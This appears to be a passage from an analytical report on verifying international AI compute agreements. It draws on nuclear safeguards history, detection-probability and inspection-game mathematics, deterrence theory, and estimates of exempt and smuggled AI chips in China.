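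Lyman describes two cases that show how long it can take to explain a shortfall. At a fuel fabrication plant in Tokaimura, Japan, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. The operator believed it had stuck to the equipment. The operator's instrument for measuring this residue had an error of about 15 percent, or some 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the diversion of a significant quantity. The operator spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment, and announced in 1996 that less than 10 kg remained unexplained.

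A pipe at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The first sign of trouble came from the plant's material accounts, but only eight months after the leak began, far beyond the one-month deadline. The operator had earlier described this accounting as near real time. Nobody stole the plutonium, and the accounts worked better than the safety instruments, some of which were faulty.

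Lyman worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and wanted stricter safeguards. In *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014), the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas concluded that the IAEA still could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time. These critics' evidence shows that the IAEA has continued to inspect plants where it cannot fully meet its own standard, but not that a state has exploited the gap.

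The IAEA once had a separate, looser goal for such plants, based on what its measurements could realistically detect. This made explicit how far the measurements fell short of the standard goal. By 1991 the IAEA had dropped the term for this looser goal from its criteria. Some observers saw this as a sign of higher standards, while Lyman suspected that it concealed how poor the measurements were.

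### The Iran deal: a year's warning

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other powers quantified the idea of detection "in time to respond". Its American negotiators wanted Iran's *breakout time* to be about a year. Breakout time is how long a violator needs to achieve its aim after starting a violation, in this case producing enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months.

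Breakout time depends on how much enriched uranium a state already has, how enriched it is, and how many centrifuges the state has to enrich it further. The deal limited all three. Iran could keep up to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to no more than 3.67 percent, and it could enrich uranium with only about 5,000 centrifuges of an early type. Negotiators could trade these limits against each other, for example by allowing some additional centrifuges in exchange for a smaller stockpile.

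A one-year breakout time was useful because governments need time to act on what inspectors find. If inspectors took one month to confirm a violation, governments took three months to agree on a response, and the response took four months to work, the whole process would take eight months. A one-year breakout time would leave four months to spare, but with a three-month breakout time, Iran would have enough enriched uranium for a weapon before governments had agreed on a response.

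Breakout time does not include all the work of building a weapon, which gives the verifier some extra margin. It was a good measure of the danger from Iran's declared facilities, but it did not account for secret ones. A secret enrichment plant could have produced the uranium while the official estimate remained at a year. To make this unlikely, the deal also let inspectors monitor Iran's uranium supply and its production of centrifuge parts, so Iran would have needed a secret source of both for such a plant.

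### Comparing 31 agreements

Have governments demanded stricter checks for more dangerous weapons? Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify* (2026), tested this with data on 31 arms control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. They gave each agreement a verification intensity score from 0 to 100, based on six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms
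- how much access inspectors have
- whether inspections start automatically or a state can delay or refuse them
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether the agreement provides for national technical means, such as satellites

The number of mechanisms and depth of access have the greatest weight, at 2.0 each. Automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's life are weighted 1.5 each. The researchers gave the other two less weight because they considered them less directly related to checking weapons.

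| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (limits on long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.69 |
| New START (its successor) | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored an average of 13.97 points higher than those on low-risk weapons, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention covers some of the most dangerous weapons but scored very low because its members never agreed on a verification protocol. The Open Skies Treaty scored above the average for the high-risk group. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to politics. They think the United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict checks because each had the same incentive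 and ability to demand them. This explanation fits the bilateral treaties well but fits the Iran deal poorly, because that deal had several parties and placed nearly all the nuclear limits and inspections on one of them.

The score measures how much verification an agreement contains, which can differ greatly from how certain the verifier is. Krass notes that states could verify the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 with very high confidence using their own monitoring equipment. Such a treaty needs few inspections, so it would earn few points for them. Conversely, many inspections may still miss a secret site. The weights are also a matter of judgement. At a two-day research event, the team built a tool that lets users change them and see how the rankings shift.

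Wan and colleagues expect governments to agree more easily on additional reporting and on events that trigger a review than on deep access to AI systems and training data. Their dataset contains no AI agreements, so they are extrapolating from weapons agreements. If they are right, governments would probably resist the AI Frontiers proposal to put inspectors inside whole laboratories, because it requires deep access.

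### How far the comparison with AI holds

The closest parallel to verifying AI agreements is the IAEA's work with nuclear material. Chips, like plutonium, are a scarce physical ingredient that inspectors can count. Compute accounting resembles material accounting at a reprocessing plant and has the same weakness. If the inspected party has enough chips, a small percentage error can hide a serious violation. Proposals to combine several independent checks on data centres also resemble the IAEA's use of cameras and seals.

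An inspector can detect missing plutonium by taking inventory after it was diverted, but counting chips won't reveal past misuse, because a prover can use a chip for forbidden work overnight and return it to permitted work in the morning. A verifier of AI therefore needs a record of what the chips did between visits, which is harder to obtain than a record of where they were.

The INF Treaty's approach is also difficult to copy for AI chips, because states want to keep the chips for business and science. Medium-range missiles had no civilian use, so two states could destroy them all and treat any that remained as a violation. States could instead ban a class of AI activity, such as training runs above a certain size, but an inspector cannot recognise a forbidden run by looking at the building.

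Brown's double bind may also be weaker for AI. It relied on arsenals so large that a small secret addition would change little. The argument could still hold if two states have similar AI systems and neither can gain much from a modest lead. But if a state believes that a slightly better system could help to build a much better one, it may consider even a small hidden project significant. States would then have to argue over whether a marginal advantage in AI matters, as they did with nuclear weapons, but with less experience to settle the question.

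Above all, no agreed significant quantity of compute exists. The IAEA could choose 8 kg of plutonium because a bomb requires a definite amount of material. Dangerous AI has no equally definite unit, since a verifier might worry about one large training run or about many running copies of an existing system, and these need different amounts of compute. There is also no agreed estimate of how long a state would need to turn hidden chips into a dangerous capability, comparable to the IAEA's conversion times for nuclear material. Negotiators can still set a detection probability, but until they agree on both figures, they have not specified what the verifier must detect or by when.

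An AI agreement could begin with provisional figures, as the IAEA did. It might state the amount of compute in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations developers count to measure the size of a training run. But this figure would need regular revision, whereas the IAEA has kept its plutonium figure at 8 kg since the 1970s. If better methods halved the compute needed for a dangerous system every year, a threshold equivalent to 8,000 chips would have to fall to 1,000 after three years.

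## How likely must detection be, and how is that calculated?

Once negotiators have agreed how much forbidden computing counts as serious and how soon the verifier must notice it, they have to choose a *detection probability*, the chance that the verifier notices a given violation within that time. The necessary probability depends on what a prover would gain by cheating and what it would lose if caught, so it varies between agreements. The verifier also has to estimate how likely its checks are to detect a violation, which is easy when it checks a random sample but much harder when the prover knows where the checks are weak.

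### Random samples

Suppose that 1 percent of a data centre's records conceal forbidden work, and the verifier examines records at random. Each pick has a 99 percent chance of landing on an honest record. The chance that 100 picks all do so is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 percent, so the verifier has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them,

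detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the records are false, 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false record. If only 0.1 percent are false, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance, and the verifier needs 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance is three divided by the fraction of records that are false.

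The formula does not include the total number of records, so a sample of 300 works as well for a billion records as for 100,000. This makes sampling attractive for large data centres. Sampling works poorly when a serious violation fits inside one item. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes a store with 100 sealed casks of used reactor fuel, each holding enough plutonium for many bombs. A thief has to break only one seal, so inspectors must check 50 seals to have a 50 percent chance of finding it.

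A large training run is easier to catch because it spreads over many chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, introduced the idea of sampling AI chips to verify compliance with rules on training. (Chinchilla is a language model.) Each chip would save, at random moments, a fingerprint of the part of the AI model in its memory. An inspector would later pick chips at random and read their fingerprints, and the party being inspected would have to produce a training record that accounts for each one. Inspectors would also check the chips for physical signs of tampering, because a state with unlimited access to a chip could probably defeat its security features but would find it hard to hide the damage.

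The inspector has to find only one chip from the forbidden run. Take a run of about 10^25 FLOP, which would occupy 314 H100 chips for a year, and a prover with 100,000 chips. The run uses 0.31 percent of them. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95 percent of those in the run will have saved at least one in any given month. The fraction that could incriminate the prover is therefore about 0.3 percent, and a 90 percent chance of detection takes about 770 checks, spread over the year. Shavit's figures for other runs show how strongly the burden depends on size:

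| Size of training run | H100 chips needed for a year | Checks a year if the prover has 100,000 chips | Checks a year if the prover has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3, a 2020 model) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

A prover could use fewer chips for longer, but inspectors would then have more opportunities to pick each one. Shavit calculates that this raises the chance of escape by less than 5 percent. Several provers could also pool their chips, so that the forbidden run uses only a small share of each stockpile. To guard against this, the verifier could treat the world's chips as one population. For 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100, catching a 10^25 FLOP run would take about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that is 232 inspectors,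 slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. If the stockpile grew tenfold, the verifier would need ten times as many inspectors or would have to give up on catching runs of that size.

The 90 percent figure applies only to runs at least twice as large as the legal limit. A fingerprint saved before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the prover could have stopped before reaching it.

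A verifier can also sample records of the work instead of the chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a complete system based on this idea. It relies on network devices like the one Cankaya and colleagues designed, which send the verifier only fingerprints, or *hashes*, of the traffic, while the prover keeps the data. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the prover must feed the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre. These computers rerun the calculation, test it against the rules and release little more than whether it passed. Since the verifier already holds the hashes, the prover cannot change a record after learning that it was chosen.

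Such an audit could need few extra processors. Cankaya considers a data centre with 200,000 processors that answers 17 billion requests a day, and a verifier that checks a small sample of those requests with zero-knowledge proofs. For a medium-sized model, 100 extra processors could produce proofs for about 11,000 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. If more than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules, a day's audit would have at least a 95 percent chance of finding one that did. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many processors for the same assurance, if the computation needed for proofs keeps growing as it has for smaller models.

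But 0.028 percent of 17 billion is nearly 5 million requests a day. That may be harmless if the rule covers the quality of a commercial service, but a few million answers could be plenty for a team designing a weapon.

Cankaya's figures also assume that every check detects a violation when it lands on one. If checks detect only half of the violations they land on, 300 checks have a 78 percent chance of catching a 1 percent violation instead of 95 percent, and the verifier needs 600 checks to get back to 95 percent.

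More checks cannot make up for chips outside the sample. The prover in the earlier example has a million chips, of which the verifier covers 800,000. If 300 random checks on the covered chips find nothing wrong, a violation probably involves less than 1 percent of them, or fewer than 8,000 chips. Adding the 200,000 uncovered chips, up to 208,000 could still be doing forbidden work. Ten times as many checks would reduce that total only to 200,800.

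Shavit likewise cautions that chip sampling can provide assurance only about chips the prover lets the verifier monitor. Some chips would probably be exempt, because AI chips are also used for work such as climate modelling, and nobody can yet reliably distinguish that work from AI work. Shavit therefore expects verifiers to press provers to include a larger share of their chips over time.

### Layers and weak points

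A verifier that cannot make one check reliable enough can add another. If two independent checks each have a 70 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that both miss it is 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3), so the chance that at least one catches it is 91 percent. A third such check would raise this to about 97 percent.

Baker and colleagues apply this idea on a larger scale with six *layers* of verification, each of which could verify compliance by itself if fully built:

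- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Six independent layers that each caught a violation only 30 percent of the time would together catch it 88 percent of the time.

This calculation holds only if the checks are independent. Suppose again that two checks each catch 70 percent of violations, but that in one case out of five the prover has found a trick that defeats both. Each check must then catch 87.5 percent of violations in the remaining cases to reach 70 percent overall. If the checks are independent in those cases, together they catch 79 percent of all violations instead of 91 percent. If they always failed together, the total would stay at 70 percent.

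Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", which is plausible for a power meter and a whistleblower. It is less plausible for monitoring devices with similar parts, or for whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which a prover can weaken together by employing only a few loyal people. In Cankaya's system, the prover, the verifier and a third party each supply computers to repeat the same calculation, and security depends on those computers not sharing a flaw. A state could build a copy of the whole system and practise against it in secret. Still, an attack would have to get past every layer at once, each time the prover used it.

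Layers combine in this way only if they cover the same violation. Two checks on reports, each with a 70 percent chance of detection, do not help find a hidden data centre, so a prover that can choose how to cheat can pick the violation least likely to be detected. If that violation is a hidden data centre, and a single search has a 40 percent chance of finding it, adding a third check on reports leaves the chance of detection at 40 percent, while adding a second, independent search of the same quality raises it to 64 percent.

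The verifier should therefore spend any additional money on detecting whatever a well-informed prover would try. The prover can also lower its chance of being caught by splitting a violation among several places. If 1 percent of all records are false, 300 checks catch the prover 95 percent of the time. If the prover moves half of the forbidden work to a site the verifier has not found, the same checks catch it 78 percent of the time. Moving the work helps the prover only if the chance of exposing the secret site is small enough.

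### What to believe after an alarm

Detection probability is the chance of an alarm if the prover is cheating. A government deciding how to react needs to know the chance that the prover is cheating if an alarm goes off. These two probabilities can differ greatly because honest provers also set off alarms. Statisticians call a false alarm a type I error and a missed violation a type II error.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 provers are cheating, and the verifier detects 90 percent of cheats but raises a false alarm against 5 percent of honest provers. It will raise 90 true alarms and 45 false ones, so the chance that an alarm is genuine is 90 out of 135, or about 67 percent. Of the 865 provers that set off no alarm, 10, or about 1.2 percent, are cheating.

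The answer depends on how suspicious the verifier was to begin with:

| Chance of cheating before the check | Chance after no alarm | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 95% |

Two governments could therefore honestly disagree about what the same alarm from the same equipment means. A government that trusts the prover would think the alarm was probably a fault, while one that already suspected the prover would be almost certain of a violation.

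If the verifier starts out believing there is a 10 percent chance of a violation and wants to be 90 percent sure of one after an alarm, it has to cut the false alarm rate from 5 percent to about 1 percent. It could also follow each alarm with a second test of the same quality. If that test also raises an alarm, the chance of a violation rises from 67 to about 97 percent, and if it does not, the chance falls to 17 percent. This works only if the tests can go wrong for different reasons, because a software fault that caused the first alarm could easily cause the second.

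False alarms also accumulate. A monthly test with a 5 percent false alarm rate has a 46 percent chance of flagging an honest prover at least once a year. Adding layers makes the problem worse if any one of them can raise the alarm. With a 5 percent false alarm rate per layer, two layers flag an honest prover almost 10 percent of the time, and six do so 26 percent of the time. The verifier could react only when two layers both raise the alarm, which lowers the pair's false alarm rate to 0.25 percent. But if each layer catches 70 percent of violations, both catch the same violation only 49 percent of the time.

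Systems that check thousands of records a day need extremely low error rates. If one honest record in 10,000 failed Cankaya's check through a technical fault, 11,000 daily checks would produce about one false alarm a day. A rate of one in a million would produce about four a year. Cankaya lists possible causes, from a cosmic ray that flips a bit to software that mishandles an unusual case. The agreement would soon collapse if the parties treated every fault as cheating, but dismissing faults too readily would give cheats an excuse. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system for common faults and agree in advance how they will investigate an alarm.

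The absence of alarms is evidence against cheating only where cheating could have triggered an alarm. In the example above, it lowered the chance of cheating from 10 percent to 1.2 percent. If half of cheating provers would use uncovered chips, it lowers the chance only to about 6 percent. If all of them would, the chance stays at 10 percent no matter how long the monitors run without an alarm.

### How much detection deters

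An agreement can work without catching many cheats if the risk of being caught persuades provers to comply. Let G be what a prover gains if it cheats and the verifier misses it, and L what it loses if the verifier catches it. Both are relative to what the prover would have had by complying. With a detection probability of p, cheating brings an average of

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is negative, and cheating does not pay, when

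p > G / (G + L)

The required probability of detection depends only on the ratio of G to L. If the loss from being caught equals the gain from success, the probability must exceed 50 percent. If the loss is nine times the gain, it must exceed 10 percent, and if the gain is nine times the loss, it must exceed 90 percent.

The probability in this condition covers the whole time the prover needs to succeed, so a verifier with a modest chance of noticing a project each month may have a high chance of noticing it before it is finished. The table assumes a year-long project with an equal and independent chance of detection each month. Its last column allows for a verifier that wrongly punishes honest provers 5 percent of the time.

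| Stakes | Detection probability needed | Monthly chance that achieves this over a year | Detection probability needed if the verifier punishes 5% of honest provers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 9G | 10% | 0.9% | 14.5% |
| L = G | 50% | 5.6% | 52.5% |
| G = 9L | 90% | 17.5% | 90.5% |

Wrongful punishment weakens deterrence because a prover that complies may still be punished. The effect is largest where the verifier relies on a severe penalty. With L at nine times G, punishing one honest prover in five would raise the required detection probability from 10 to 28 percent.

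If the project takes three months instead of twelve, the monthly chance of detection needed in the hardest case rises from 17.5 percent to about 54 percent. Better algorithms or faster chips could therefore weaken deterrence by shortening the project, even if monitoring stayed as good.

The necessary probability of detection also depends on whether a prover that is caught keeps what it gained. Shavit notes that once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy it without anyone noticing. If the prover keeps the full gain but faces a penalty nine times as large, the necessary probability rises only from 10 to 11 percent. If the penalty merely equals the gain, a prover that is certain to be caught breaks even, and if the penalty is any smaller, the prover benefits from cheating even when detection is certain. To deny the prover its gain, a verifier has to catch the training run before it ends.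 Shavit suggests doing this by setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the legal limit and sampling chips continuously.

Cankaya uses a similar rule, taken from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. Cankaya concludes that the verifier does not have to make every forbidden calculation impossible, because a state that wants to keep its cheating secret fails if the verifier catches it even once.

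Any such rule is limited because nobody can measure G or L very accurately. A government may not know what a lead in AI would be worth to itself, let alone to its rival. The condition is still useful for testing a proposal. Anyone who thinks 50 percent detection is enough must believe that the prover would lose at least as much if caught as it would gain if it succeeded.

### Choosing when to inspect

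So far the detection probability has been a fixed number. In practice it depends on when the verifier chooses to inspect and when the prover, who is watching the verifier, chooses to cheat. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the 1960s as the *inspection game*. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines the aim as finding the best inspection plan against a party that breaks the rules strategically, and ideally one that induces it to obey them. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes the theory as an extension of ordinary statistical testing to cases where a violator tries to avoid detection, which defects in a factory's products do not.

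In 1962, Melvin Dresher analysed one of the earliest inspection games, in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover and the other side can count the visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution. In the simplest case, there are two periods and one inspection, and a violator loses as much if caught as it gains if it succeeds. If the inspector always visits in the same period, the violator can safely cheat in the other.

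The inspector does best by inspecting in the first period with a probability of one third, and otherwise in the second. A prover that cheats at once then has a two in three chance of success and a one in three chance of an equal loss, which is worth a third of the full gain on average. A prover that waits has a one in three chance of seeing the inspection take place in the first period, after which it can cheat safely, so waiting is also worth a third of the full gain on average. If the inspector were equally likely to choose either period, waiting would be worth half the full gain.

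A penalty nine times as large lowers both the probability of inspecting early and the prover's average gain to 1/11. The gain never falls to zero, because the prover always has some chance of seeing the only inspection used up.

In 1966 Michael Maschler showed that the inspector does better by announcing the inspection probabilities and committing to them, while keeping the date secret. The prover then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain, because it knows that cheating earlier would bring no advantage, whereas in Dresher's version it sometimes cheats while an inspection is still to come.

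This is a reason not to give inspectors a small annual quota of visits that the prover can count. Cankaya's system largely avoids the problem because the verifier can ask about any stored record at any later date. If the prover has to keep its data long enough, it can never safely cheat during a month without an inspection.

Von Stengel also considers a prover that cheats repeatedly, such as one that steals nuclear material in small amounts until it has enough for a bomb. Under reasonable assumptions, the inspector's best plan does not depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, so the inspector can follow it without knowing about them.

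Avenhaus and Krieger measure success by how quickly inspectors detect a violation. In one of their examples, inspectors check a site thoroughly at the end of each year and can make one surprise visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter. With a fixed mid-year visit, detection would take at most six months. The best random plan chooses the three dates with probabilities of one third, one half and one sixth, and brings the average down to five and a half months.

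Randomness saves only two weeks in this case. But if the prover's gain grows steadily until the inspectors find the violation, the plan deters the violation whenever the penalty exceeds five and a half months of gains. The plan doesn't depend on the gain or the penalty, so inspectors can follow it without estimating either one. With larger penalties, they can also choose from a range of other plans that deter the prover.

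The same authors compare a few thorough visits with many brief ones. At a store with 100 sealed casks, inspectors could achieve an average detection time of six months by checking 84 seals on one surprise visit, 50 on each of two, or 46 on each of three. The single visit needs the fewest checks in total, but it takes seven hours, and inspectors may have only two or three hours for seals on a day trip.

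Choosing a detection probability for a state amounts to making an assumption about its gains and losses. Because incentives differ between states, these models can't supply one probability for all of them. When IAEA administrators tried to apply a single figure to every state, the statistician Carl Bennett objected that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem."

### After detection

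All these calculations assume that a prover suffers when the verifier catches it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, questioned this assumption before most of the mathematics existed. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection may not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He developed the point the following year in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?"

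If other governments punish a detected violation only some of the time, and the prover otherwise keeps its gain, the number to compare with G / (G + L) is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response. If G and L are equal, this product has to exceed 50 percent. If a verifier detects 90 percent of violations and governments respond to only half of those it detects, the product is 45 percent, which is too low. Raising detection to 99 percent would still leave it just below 50 percent, but raising the chance of a response to 60 percent would bring it to 54 percent.

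The necessary detection probability also depends on the kind of response the violator expects. Iklé distinguished restorative measures, which return the military situation to what it would have been without the agreement, from punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off. A violator that expects only restoration risks nothing, a position Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even." L in the deterrence condition is then zero, so the necessary detection probability is 100 percent. To deter cheating, the other side has to be visibly willing to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

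Iklé doubted that governments would do this. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts his reasons. The injured country might not want to endanger its other long-term policies. People around the world would soon forget the offence. Sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and a clever violator could exploit weaknesses in international organisations.

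Roberts replies that governments had gained many more tools since 1961. Treaties had created bodies to handle compliance disputes, the UN Security Council had taken on a role in enforcing treaties, and governments had learned more about when sanctions work. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to influence North Korea's leaders during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s.

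Roberts found that, despite these tools, few violators had returned to compliance without a change of regime, and concluded that the problem had hardly changed. Allies doubted American evidence after earlier accusations had failed to convince them, and many states had little interest in punishing a violation that did not threaten them. East Asian governments cared little about Iraq's weapons, and Middle Eastern governments cared little about those of North Korea, which tested a nuclear weapon five years after Roberts wrote.

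An AI agreement between two rivals might be easier to enforce than a treaty with many members, because each rival would feel directly threatened by the other's violation. Each could respond by abandoning its own restraint. This response is quick and needs nobody else's consent, but it is close to what Iklé called restoration. It punishes the violator only as much as the violator still values the agreement, and a prover that had used its secret head start to build a much stronger system might no longer care. Baker and colleagues list harsher options, including sanctions, export controls, cyberattacks and military strikes. They note that these would also hurt the states that used them, which is one reason a prover might doubt that any state would use them.

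Hardware could answer Iklé more directly. Some of the hardware that Baker and colleagues consider would block forbidden work, so the same device would detect a violation and respond to it without waiting for a political decision. To prevent abuse, Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any such enforcement. But a prover that cheated with chips outside the agreement would not be using this hardware, so other governments would still have to find the violation and decide how to respond.

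## Where does uncovered compute come from, and how large is it?

An agreement might deliberately exclude military and intelligence systems, small clusters, older chips or consumer graphics cards. Undeclared chips may come from smugglers or from a domestic factory that did not report making them, and may run in data centres the verifier does not know about.

Negotiators can write the size of an exemption into the treaty and argue over whether it is too large, but they have only estimates for undeclared chips. In the leading estimate of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, the high end is more than five times the low end.

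The verifier knows the size of an exemption only if the prover must declare how many chips it covers. If a treaty excluded military data centres without requiring a count, the prover could keep any number of chips in them. If the prover had to declare the total number of military chips, say 50,000, but not their locations, the verifier could include that number in its accounts and ask questions if chips kept leaving civilian sites.

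### What negotiators might leave out

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates who owns the world's AI chips. It counts them in *H100-equivalents*, so a chip with twice the peak performance of Nvidia's H100 counts as two. Google owns about 5 million, or around a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of roughly 20 million at the end of 2025. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70 percent. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad, and everyone else owns the remaining quarter.

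Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from the revenue that chip companies report and divides the chips among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. The resulting estimates have wide margins. For the chips Google designs itself, the central estimate is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 3.1 to 4.5 million. The figures don't list armed forces and intelligence agencies separately, so each government would have to supply the size of its own military exemption.

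Exempting older chips would leave out little computing power if sales keep growing as they have. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, chips more than one year old account for 40 percent (1 ÷ 2.5) of all the computing power ever sold, those more than two years old for 16 percent, and those more than three years old for about 6 percent. The true shares are probably smaller, because sales grew even faster in 2023. But if the agreement slowed chip production, chips old enough to be exempt would make up a growing share of the total.

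Small clusters are harder to count. Baker and colleagues use a threshold of thousands of high-end chips but suggest that one of hundreds of thousands might be more practical, since the largest AI projects were already near that scale in early 2025. A higher threshold would cover less compute. If it covered only the five largest American owners, almost 30 percent of the world's AI compute would be left out.

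The amount of uncovered compute also depends on whether the threshold applies to each site or to each owner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could be used together for a large training run, so verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Baker and colleagues count all the chips one entity controls as a single cluster, wherever they are. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 chips and a company has 40 sites with 5,000 chips each. The company would have to declare all 200,000 chips under a per-owner threshold but none under a per-site threshold.

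A very low threshold would close most of these gaps in principle, but the agreement would then have to cover consumer graphics cards. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the same computing power as 33 H100s. To verify how a prover uses a few tens of AI chips, the verifier would have to make sure that nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards, which are sold to the public. At a threshold of 10,000 H100s, the equivalent is about 30,000 gaming cards, and buying that many would be much more conspicuous.

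The comparison counts only peak arithmetic and leaves out memory and the connections between chips, but it still shows that AI chips are hard to define by speed. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, also has about a third of an H100's peak performance, so a rule based on speed alone would treat it like a gaming card. Low thresholds also require more precise checks. Baker and colleagues decline to name an exact threshold because a slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time.

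### Smuggled chips

Chips smuggled into China are the closest available test case for undeclared compute, because researchers have had to estimate a stock that its sellers tried to hide. These chips are not undeclared in the strict sense, since no AI agreement yet obliges China to report its chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

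The researchers estimated both how many smuggled chips were diverted from their lawful routes and how many were sold in China. The two totals should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

For diversion, they listed cases from indictments and investigative journalism, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up about 90% of this total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. In the other, according to press reports, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find at Megaspeed's data centres. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

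The researchers then guessed that investigators detect about 25 percent of smuggling, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If investigators detect 25 percent of smuggled chips, the true total is four times the known number. At 10 percent it is ten times the known number, and at 80 percent it is 1.25 times. After adjusting for doubtful allegations, the researchers obtained a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents from the diversion method.

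The resale method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. There could plausibly have been 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The method gave a median estimate of 700,000 chips. It draws on work from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though its researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

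Epoch AI compares its results with those of CNAS and of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology:

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents smuggled | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

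The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk built its estimate on CNAS's, and Epoch AI modelled its resale method on the same work, so a mistake in CNAS's assumptions could affect all of them.

Epoch AI's comparison implies that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by legal import or domestic production. If China declared only those, an agreement would miss roughly 35 percent of its compute on the central estimate, 19 percent at the low end and 57 percent at the high end. The 20 percent in Harack and colleagues' thought experiment is therefore close to the most favourable of these estimates.

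China could declare the smuggled chips too. Selling them is not illegal there, and the United States could promise not to penalise owners who came forward. Much of the unknown gap would then be known, though the verifier would still have to judge whether the owners had declared everything.

Newer evidence suggests that the trade has grown. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry, and give no margin of error. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 watts with cooling and other equipment. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes this overhead, it would power about 1.1 million H100s. The total in H100-equivalents would be higher if many of the chips are newer models, which do more work per watt.

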